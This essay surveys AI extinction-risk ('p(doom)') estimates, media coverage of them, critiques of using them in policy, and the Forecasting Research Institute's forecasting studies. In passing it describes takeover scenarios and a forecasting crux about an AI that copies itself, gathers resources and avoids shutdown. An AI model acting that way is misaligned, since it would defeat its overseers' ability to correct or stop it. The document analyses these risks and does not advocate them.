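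A flat 0% is even harder to defend, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Prakash Narayanan, who co-hosts the show *AI in the AM*, says his p(doom) by 2050 is "literally zero". He argues that no single AI can take over, because many AI systems will compete and somebody has to pay for every data centre. That argument supports a lower estimate, but the estimate could be zero only if competition were certain to prevent a takeover.

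Liron Shapira asked Narayanan to imagine an incident far more shocking than the Hugging Face hack. Narayanan replied that he expected much crazier things to happen, and that all biological creatures might die, but he completely ruled out the death of all humans. He gives a 5% chance that people will have replaced every human body with silicon by 2050. Presumably he would count those silicon minds as human, so his zero depends on a definition of survival that many people wouldn't accept.

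### Do the two ends dominate coverage?

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, complained in September 2026 that only two opinions seemed to be "cutting through". One was that AI has a good chance of killing us all, and the other was that such warnings are just marketing for AI companies.

Kantrowitz's two opinions don't correspond to p(doom) estimates of 99% and 0%. The first includes people like Hubinger, whose estimate leaves a large chance of survival. The second is about motives, and someone with a p(doom) of 5% could hold it. LeCun, whose own number is close to zero, called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

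Kantrowitz was also giving an impression, and two other writers described that month's coverage as dominated by one side. A columnist wrote in the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that nearly every news site and cable show had taken up the idea of doom. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complained that journalists had hardly questioned the researchers' authority.

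Settling whether news coverage favors extreme estimates would require taking a defined sample of articles, recording every estimate and whether it appeared in the headline, and comparing the results with what experts believe. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, about half of the answers were between 1% and 25%. If half of the estimates in the news were also in that range, the complaint about extremes would be wrong.

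Individual stories show how an extreme number can get more prominence than a moderate one. *A mesterséges intelligencia robotjai hamarosan eltörlik az emberiséget a Föld színéről* (October 2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, announced that AI robots would soon wipe humanity off the face of the earth. It relied on the 99.9% estimate Yampolskiy gave on the podcast in 2024. Further down, it mentioned the 5% median from Katja Grace's 2023 survey and quoted her as saying that experts disagree more about whether the risk is 1% or 20%. But such stories are easy to find by searching for Yampolskiy, so finding them doesn't show how common they are.

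### Why the middle is harder to hear

Debates are easier to advertise when the participants disagree sharply. In *Roman Yampolskiy Loses It With AI Expert*, the newsletter seemorerocks promotes a "fiery head-to-head" between Yampolskiy and Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who calls predictions like his unscientific. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, also took part, but the description doesn't include his opinion.

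When Alexander publicly challenged Pinker to a debate, podcasters and debating societies sent him many offers to host it before Pinker had replied. Pinker objected that live debates are confrontational and don't help anybody find the truth. Alexander agreed and admitted that he hadn't proposed one for that purpose. They exchanged open letters instead, which gave both of them room for detail.

The debate format doesn't always reward extreme estimates. Shapira's own estimate is 50%, and he usually debates people with low ones. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wanted everyone to read Yudkowsky and Soares's book of the same name, whether or not they agreed with it. He also planned a public discussion with Soares about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Aaronson's p(doom) is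 5–50%, so he and Soares are not at opposite extremes.

A middling view also takes longer to explain. Someone at 99.9% can say "we're all going to die", and someone at 0% can say "no, we aren't". Someone at 10% has to explain why the danger is real, why a catastrophe probably won't happen, and why "probably" isn't good enough. In Kantrowitz's article, the two opinions he objects to take one sentence, while his own takes six numbered points. He thinks that nobody can quantify the risk, that the researchers' fears are sincere, and that it would be unwise to dismiss them.

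Headline writers can make a careful view sound certain. The *L.A. Times* column relies on Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because they depend on untestable assumptions. Vermeer and his colleagues had studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They found that causing extinction would be very hard but "cannot be ruled out". The column's headline nevertheless began with "No", and the columnist told readers that AI "is not poised to extinguish humankind".

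Some critics can't be placed on the scale. Ball argues that the real objection is to how the debate is framed, not to the probabilities, so a percentage wouldn't express his view. An editor looking for the opposite of 99.9% may put someone like him at 0%, although he never gave that estimate.

A moderate p(doom) estimate can also spread around the world in a day if it comes from someone at a leading AI company and the outcome is the death of everyone. The best evidence is Hubinger's estimate, which was probably the most widely reported of 2026. At a little over 10%, it is much closer to even odds than LeCun's or Yampolskiy's.

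Still, few readers would have thought of Hubinger's 10% as moderate. It is an ordinary answer among AI researchers, but Kantrowitz counted estimates of 10% or higher as part of the opinion that AI has a good chance of killing us all. Hubinger's estimate may have spread so widely partly because 10% already sounded extreme to people outside the field.

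## Whether the numbers deserve any weight in policy

A former British minister cited Evan Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for an international treaty on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, then computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody should use a p(doom) this way. They said they reissued the essay in October 2026 because p(doom) was driving public debate and policy more than ever, and the estimates had become no more rigorous.

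In "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability owes them a reason they can check. A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to similar past cases, by deriving it from a theory, or by asking people to trust the judgement of someone with a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the numbers shouldn't drive policy, because extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases and no tested theory, and nobody can verify who is good at judging such rare events.

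Narayanan and Kapoor want the people who receive extinction forecasts, especially policymakers, to know that no validated method produced the numbers. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, object to the forecasts as academic work, or ask safety advocates to stop giving probabilities. They think numerical forecasts are generally good, and Narayanan advises an expert panel at the Forecasting Research Institute.

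They also largely agree that a unique event can have a probability. Liron Shapira, in the description of Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), attributes the essay to "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology", but that criticism applies to someone who rejects such probabilities in principle.

### Why a government needs more than a number

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask to see their evidence. A forecast used to justify a law needs an explanation because people can't ignore the law the way they can ignore a racing tip. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would burden the people and companies that benefit from open models.

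Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, argues that forecasts of doom also narrow the debate. He borrows the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's phrase "technologies of hubris" for risk assessments and forecasts that make a political decision look technical, so that only approved experts can take part in a decision that affects everyone. One of his examples is *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer simulation to give scientific authority to 1970s fears of overpopulation.

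In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Jake Gold (2026), an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, argues that the percentage itself misleads people because it implies both expertise and evidence. No field has a record of predicting human extinction, and the "10%" given by Anthropic's head of alignment science doesn't come from data or a model, but most people who hear it from him will assume that an expert worked it out.

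Gold is right about the evidence. His argument about expertise is weaker, because it relies partly on how young the speakers are (Hubinger left college in 2019). If there is no established field, a longer career wouldn't make somebody an expert in it. Geoffrey Hinton, who has decades more experience, also called the same figure "not unreasonable". Gold would like people to warn about AI without numbers, but Jacob Coxon's resignation post did that and still helped start a panic.

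Scott Alexander had defended probabilities for one-off events earlier in 2024, in the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that words are less useful than numbers. If an engineer tells a space agency that a Mars landing by 2050 is "unlikely", the agency doesn't know whether she means 5% or 25%, and it might plan differently for each. He also argues that giving a percentage doesn't imply having any particular amount of evidence, which people can ask about separately. You would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and you would give the same chance to a coin you suspect is biased if you didn't know which way.

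Someone who reads "10%" in a headline can't ask the speaker to explain it, as they could in a conversation. People also interpret the numbers differently. Lina Khan considered herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, while Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose estimates are about a thousand times lower.

Still, numbers can reveal mistakes that words would hide. Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, shows this by accident in a reply to the essay, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She imagines someone who puts extinction from AI at one in a million. This person sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. Hickman calls this a tenfold increase, but it is a thousandfold increase. The numbers also contradict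 each other, because the chance of the attack *and* extinction would be

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. That is ten times the person's estimate of extinction from any AI cause. If Hickman had written "very unlikely" and "more worried", nobody could have spotted the problem.

Alexander compares "Bengio's p(doom) is 20%" to "climatologists believe global warming is real". From either statement, you learn that a knowledgeable person found some arguments convincing, and you can read those arguments. But a government that wants to pass a law still has to be able to give the arguments itself. It also can't defer to AI researchers as it can to climatologists, because the researchers' estimates are too far apart.

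### Past cases

Forecasters have looked for precedents in animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Philip Tetlock has argued that events often look more unique than they are. A Greek exit from the eurozone seemed unprecedented in 2015 because no country had left, but one could compare it to past failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor quote this argument and reply that extinction from AI resembles past events far less than a Greek exit did.

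They admit that this is a difference of degree, so past cases can be of some use. Alexander gives the example that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, which is a reason to start with a low estimate for AI. But AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts, so you can't treat it as a typical technology. This gives you a rough starting point, but it isn't precise enough to choose between 1% and 10%.

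Counting deaths caused by AI so far wouldn't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that there are too few to establish a trend. Any trend would probably suggest a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe today's AI, not the future systems people fear.

Hickman replies that governments already have to think about risks with very few precedents. She cites James Acton, who compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting the 2024 US election from elections before 1804. He still thought the nuclear forecast was worth attempting, because doing so makes people ask what would raise or lower the risk.

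Her best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Metaculus users gave it a 34% chance in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before it happened. *Foreign Policy* had said that Russia probably wouldn't invade, and Al Jazeera had published an article saying it would not. The Metaculus forecasts were more useful than either. But unlike extinction from AI, a Russian invasion of Ukraine had a precedent, in 2014, and forecasts of it could be checked within weeks.

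### Theory

A good theory can produce a probability without many past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts the chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the burglar is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, and the rest of the man's behaviour is predictable.

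Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to estimate how often larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help scientists calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Researchers have tried to do something similar for AI by estimating how much computing power the human brain uses. Even a correct estimate would only help predict when human-level AI might arrive, not whether people would lose control of it.

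Nobody has a tested model of AI takeover. A forecaster can divide the risk into steps and multiply their probabilities, but somebody still has to estimate each probability by judgment. The forecaster's model could also be wrong, and the model can't be used to calculate how likely that is.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, raised a related objection, telling CNN that scientific claims must be falsifiable because otherwise they resemble religious arguments. That standard is too strict if she means the percentage itself, since a single day's weather can't disprove a forecaster's 70% chance of rain either.

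The objection works better against the steps that supposedly lead to extinction. Khlaaf says nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and someone had to bring the Stuxnet computer worm into Iran's facilities on a USB drive. People can check these claims. Nate Soares replied that he was worried about an AI that "does not need to take our nukes", because it could start with almost nothing and build its own. Nobody can examine such a system yet, so it is hard to see what evidence could prove him wrong today.

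Michael Vermeer of RAND similarly complains that people mistake "prophecies", with their untestable assumptions, for quantitative forecasts by qualified experts, according to the L.A. Times. He described his own study of routes to extinction in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (*Scientific American*, May 2025). He considers pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*.

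Studying specific routes to extinction still involves untestable assumptions. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* notes that RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads. Yet RAND considered it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough potent greenhouse gases to kill everyone. The article asks why an AI that could take over factories to heat the planet couldn't also make more warheads. But readers can see that assumption and dispute it, which they couldn't do if RAND had published only a percentage.

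### Whether a good record can vouch for a number

You can use a forecaster's number without knowing how they reached it if they are usually right. Alexander's example is Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record. If the team is well calibrated and gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader would do better to use that number than to guess. Alexander thinks it is reasonable to call 17% the chance of impeachment.

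Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good track record lends weight to forecasts about elections and wars. But being good at one kind of question doesn't prove that a person is good at a very different kind. If someone with a superb record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, you wouldn't believe it.

They also argue that ordinary scoring barely notices when people exaggerate rare risks. Suppose two forecasters answer many questions about events that each have a 1% chance of happening. One always says 1% and the other always says 10%. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are

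1% forecast: 0.01 × (0.01 − 1)² + 0.99 × (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0099

10% forecast: 0.01 × (0.10 − 1)² + 0.99 × (0.10 − 0)² = 0.0180

The second forecaster overstates the danger by a factor of ten, but this adds only about 0.008 to the score for that question. Saying that a fair coin has a 59% chance of landing heads would add the same amount. If a tenth of a forecaster's questions were about such rare events, the mistake would add less than 0.001 to the average score, and the forecaster could easily offset that with slightly better judgement about elections.

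In a more extreme thought experiment, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine that F always states the true probability and G does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that F and G would each have to answer about a trillion questions for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect G's mistake.

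This goes too far. The number is so large partly because F and G answer *different* questions, so luck swamps the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only when the true probability was below 1%. On those questions G's score would be worse by about 0.000033 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.00058. The number of such questions required for a 95% chance that F comes out ahead is roughly

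(1.645 × 0.00058 / 0.000033)² ≈ 800

Only one question in a hundred is that rare in their example, so F and G would have to answer about 80,000 questions in total. That is a lot, but far fewer than a trillion, and a researcher who asked only about rare events would need just 800. A forecaster who said 10% instead of 1% would be even easier to catch, because about one of every 100 events would happen rather than ten.

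Researchers can test whether somebody exaggerates rare risks in general, but not whether that person is good at predicting extinction from AI. A record of predicting rare financial crashes or epidemics would be some evidence, but a government would have to decide how far to trust it on such a different question.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the wide range of estimates shows that nobody knows much. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) contrasts two of the groups she discusses. Nine forecasters put the chance that AI will kill most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. A larger group that included superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of this century at 0.38%. Some of that gap exists because the groups estimated different outcomes by different dates. But Véliz says the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

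### Doing nothing also assumes something about the risk

Unreliable numbers don't show that the risk is low. Aryeh Englander made this objection in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that first published the essay. He pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and say they would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast. If nobody can estimate the risk, Englander asked, how can they be confident about it? Hickman asks how much restrictions would increase the risk.

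Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend that claim in a later essay. They also argue that people who want the state to restrict freedom have a greater burden of proof than those who oppose restrictions, and so must justify their estimates. For this reason they list several ways that forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as worried people being more likely to take up forecasting, and deliberately leave out reasons for underestimating it.

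This is a reasonable principle for a law that limits what people do to themselves, but it is less convincing when a company's product might kill people who never agreed to the risk. Véliz told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk from AI aren't the ones making the decisions, and compared this to the 2008 financial crisis. A company could also be asked to show that its product is safe enough, as drug companies must, though deciding who has the burden of proof doesn't reduce the danger.

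Bryan Cantrill, an engineer who builds computers, is more worried about the harm a warning can do. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) says that as a first-year student he and some friends ran into a computer lab and shouted that a virus was spreading. Other students screamed, pulled out cables and lost their work just before finals. When he and his friends admitted they had made it up, some people didn't believe them. He concludes that experts hold the public's trust and should be especially careful when they raise the alarm.

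The story is good evidence that fear is easier to start than to stop. But Cantrill knew there was no virus, whereas Hubinger apparently believes what he says. If there had been a virus, shouting would have been right. Whether a sincere warning does more harm than good therefore depends partly on how likely the danger is, and the critics say nobody can put a number on that.

Cantrill gives reasons for thinking AI catastrophe unlikely. He argues that engineering takes more than intelligence, that robots can't yet do the physical work, and that AI has only as much power over the physical world as people allow it. He also quotes Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. His reasons are more useful to a policymaker than the rule, because Soares could use the rule too, by replying that it would be extraordinary for people to build something much smarter than themselves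 and stay in control of it.

### Policies for a risk nobody can measure

One compromise is to publish a range. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a contest about the future of AI, puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. But Bates would rather show the whole distribution, because he thinks averages mislead when the uncertainty is this large.

Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that AI is easy to control, with a 0.1% risk of doom, and a 20% chance that it is hard to control, with a 50% risk. Your overall estimate is

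0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%

If you have to decide today whether to buy insurance against doom, the 10% is what matters. But it doesn't show that the risk is either tiny or enormous, or that research to find out which would be very valuable. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% in every case would have much less reason to pay for that research.

Scenario planners consider what could happen and how people would respond, without having to estimate a probability. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, says that planners who had forecast demand for computing power without considering laptops should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer. Talking Points Memo suggests imagining a rogue AI that takes over the electrical grid in the Pacific Northwest and locks everyone out. That would be a catastrophe without killing everyone, and engineers could start working out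 how to prevent it. But an official with a limited budget can't prepare for every scenario, and even a rough idea of which are more likely would help her choose.

A commenter on *Probabilities, prioritization, and bayesian mindset* recommends robust decision making, a method for when people can't agree on the probabilities. Planners test each policy in many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them, rather than one that is best in a single forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander agrees but adds that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

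One reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* thinks that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for very similar policies, because in both cases governments should try to make the risk much smaller. Whether that is right depends on what the policy costs. Suppose a safety-testing law would reduce the risk by a hundredth of its current size, and a worldwide halt to AI development would cut it in half. With 8.3 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is:

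| Chance of extinction | Testing law | Worldwide halt |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 83 | 4,150 |
| 2% | 1.7 million | 83 million |
| 17% | 14 million | 706 million |

Now suppose the law would cost as much as saving 10,000 lives in some other way, and the halt would cause 200 million deaths by delaying new medicines. The law is worth passing whether p(doom) is 2% or 17%, but the halt is worth it only at the higher figure. Neither is worth it at one in a million. A government could therefore support cheap measures without settling the argument over p(doom), but it would need to know much more before taking the most drastic ones.

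Narayanan and Kapoor worry that this kind of calculation can justify almost anything. If you also count everyone who might be born over millions of years, even a one-in-a-million risk could justify the halt. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything you give up in this life.

The table also needs an estimate of how much each policy would reduce the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't contain. A commenter on their essay points out that we can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody did anything about them, then ask how much a mission to deflect one would help. AI has no such clear starting point, because companies already try to make their products controllable so they can sell them. The commenter concludes that probabilities are useless here. But Paul Christiano estimated the risk of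 takeover both with and without efforts to prevent it, and estimates like his are at least about how much those efforts would help.

Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, argues that warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong and draw attention away from better-supported dangers. They think governments spend far too little on protection against pandemics and large cyberattacks, both of which AI could make worse. Better preparation would help even if superintelligence never arrives. In 2019, a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would cost $1–2 per person per year in most countries. Since the 2009 flu pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made specific recommendations, most of which governments never carried out.

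## How forecasters tried to produce better estimates

Arvind Narayanan distrusts every estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, but he considers the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts "extremely valuable", according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. He can hold both opinions because many of the panel's questions are about events that people can check within a few years. The institute has also spent four years looking for better answers to questions that nobody can check soon. Its researchers define the event and the deadline in advance, give forecasters far longer than an interviewer would, and ask them to write down their reasons.

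In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist at the institute, compares this work to surveys of inflation expectations. Economists have regularly asked professional forecasters the same questions since the 1960s, so they can see how opinion has changed. Karger thinks somebody should keep a similar record for existential risk if people are going to keep discussing it.

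### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's first large attempt ran from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other possible causes of disaster. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the institute has also given those two numbers the other way round.)

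Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, discussed the questions and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers put superforecasters and experts on the same teams. In the fourth, each team read another team's reasoning and could change its forecasts one last time.

Catastrophe meant that more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died by its end. Extinction meant that the human population fell below 5,000. The table shows the median probability that AI would cause each.

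| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. At least one recorded estimate for 2030 was exactly zero, though a commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* wondered if the website had rounded it.

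The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the organisers offered money for persuading other people, but few participants changed their minds. Some participants later complained online about the quality of the discussion. One said that only about a third of his group joined in, and that a teammate thought humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world. Another reported seeing people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Inactive teammates can't be the whole explanation, though, because the most active participants hardly changed their forecasts either.

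By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check some of the short-term forecasts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. The institute reported that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. It also checked forecasts for three benchmarks that test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters had given the results that AI systems achieved a 7% to 20% chance, and the experts 21% to 44%.

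Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly four to one. The three benchmark results aren't independent pieces of evidence, because someone who expected slow progress would have been wrong about all of them. A forecaster can also be wrong about how soon AI will win a mathematics medal but right that it won't kill a tenth of humanity. The results are therefore a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' 2022 estimates of AI progress, but a weaker reason to distrust their estimates of AI risk.

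### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The tournament left open why the two groups disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (March 2024) describes a smaller study, for which the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and had them work together at length. An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by people who disagree. The worried participants were all experts in the field, while the sceptics were mainly superforecasters, so a difference in training might explain some of the disagreement.

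*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. To count, a catastrophe had to cause human extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a rich economy wouldn't count, although Paul Christiano would include it in his 22%. To check the answers, the researchers also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The worried group said 32% and the sceptics 1%, so the gap grew from about 20 percentage points to 31.

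The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. Each crux had to have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help.

An invented example shows why good cruxes are hard to find. Ann puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and Bob puts it at 0.12%. Ann thinks the evaluators have a 50% chance of finding such a system by 2030. She would move to 30% if they did and 10% if they didn't. Bob thinks they have a 5% chance, and would move to 1% or to about 0.07%. Their estimates are now 19.9 percentage points apart. The gap would grow to 29 points if the evaluators found the system and shrink to 9.9 if they didn't, so the average gap Ann expects is

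0.5 × 29 + 0.5 × 9.9 ≈ 19.5

while Bob expects

0.05 × 29 + 0.95 × 9.9 ≈ 10.9

Bob expects the question to settle half of his disagreement with Ann, because he thinks the answer will go against her. Ann expects it to settle almost none of it. Neither expects their own estimate to change on average. Ann's would move to either 30% or 10%, which average out to her current 20%. They are right to expect no average change, because someone who expects to be more worried in 2030 should already be more worried now.

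In the real study, one of the strongest cruxes was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups disagreed mainly about what would happen after 2030 and about how the world works. The groups had read each other's arguments, but neither moved much towards the other.

The sceptics and the worried group agreed much more about the distant future. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a major fall in population and very low wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Many of the sceptics evidently thought that AI could go badly wrong, but not by 2100. A sceptic with a p(doom) near zero for this century may therefore still share some of the worried group's concerns about the longer term.

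A separate project suggests that people can at least choose better questions. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts between 2022 and 2023 about which early events would affect their view of extinction from AI by 2100, and arranged these events in "conditional trees". Forecasters judged the resulting questions for 2030 nine times as informative, on average, as popular questions from existing forecasting sites. That can still be a small amount of information, as the crux that closed 5% of the gap shows.

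### Scoring forecasts before the deadline

The persuasion tournament's organisers also tried reciprocal scoring, a way to score forecasts without waiting until 2100. Forecasters predict the median answer of another skilled group and earn more the closer they get. If you think the other group is careful and well informed, your best guess at its median should be close to your best guess at the truth. The organisers can pay forecasters as soon as the other group has answered.

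The method works less well for someone who thinks the other group is wrong. Suppose you believe the risk is 10% but expect the other group to say 1%, and it does. With squared errors, where lower is better, answering 10% scores

(0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081

and answering 1% scores zero. You would do better to hide your opinion. The institute can avoid this by asking for your own estimate separately, but then it has no way to reward that estimate for being accurate. Reciprocal scoring can also reward two groups for sharing the same mistake.

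In the tournament, the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This may be because people with good judgment see less danger. It may instead be because participants with low estimates found it easier to predict the other answers, most of which were also low.

Questions about other people's answers are also easy to misread. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its expert panel in 2025, it asked members to predict what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress, then reported the answers as if they were the chances of each kind of progress. A panellist who gave rapid progress almost no chance, but expected 20% of the panel to choose it, would have answered 20%. Readers complained, the blogger titotal published an analysis of the error, and the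 institute corrected its report, according to updates in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel still uses its members' opinions to settle some questions. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* describes a question about how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. This gives a vague idea a definite test, although the result could depend on who is on the panel by then.

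### Smaller and nearer harms

Another approach is to forecast harms small enough for people to survive and count. Harford sees this as an advantage of the institute's latest project, because smaller losses "might well tell us something about larger risks".

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the judgments of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance per year of an epidemic that people cause and that kills 100,000. This rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, those yearly risks add up to

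1 − 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 3%

1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 14%

Most of the experts hadn't expected AI to match the virologists before 2030, but further tests suggested that an OpenAI model had already done it. The experts also thought that safeguards on the models, combined with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would bring the yearly risk back down to about 0.4%. A government can use that forecast more easily than a p(doom), because it is about a specific danger and includes an estimate of how much particular precautions might help.

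Small harms can only help us estimate the risk of large ones if they have similar causes. Small and large asteroids follow the same physics. But a software fault that causes $100 billion of damage isn't a small version of an AI takeover, so a decade without such a fault wouldn't rule out losing control of a superintelligence.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed the same group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and it plans to continue for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and that the panel wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation.

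The ninth survey, from May and June 2026, asked about catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute separately published the medians that assume no scenario.

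| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. If rapid progress makes a catastrophe several times as likely, forecasters who underestimated AI progress, as the superforecasters did in 2022, probably have a reason to raise their estimates of the danger too.

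In the rapid scenario, the median expert thought AI would account for about two-thirds of catastrophic risk this century, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the other dangers were substantial even without AI.

The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If it happens, both experts and superforecasters thought it was as likely as not to happen by 2035. For the experts, this implies roughly

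0.62 × 0.50 = 0.31

or a 31% chance by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

Here the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts, whereas in 2022 the experts' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was more than five times the superforecasters'. So superforecasters don't always assign low probabilities to bad outcomes from AI. The two groups may agree about what harm AI will do but disagree about whether the damage could spread to a tenth of humanity.

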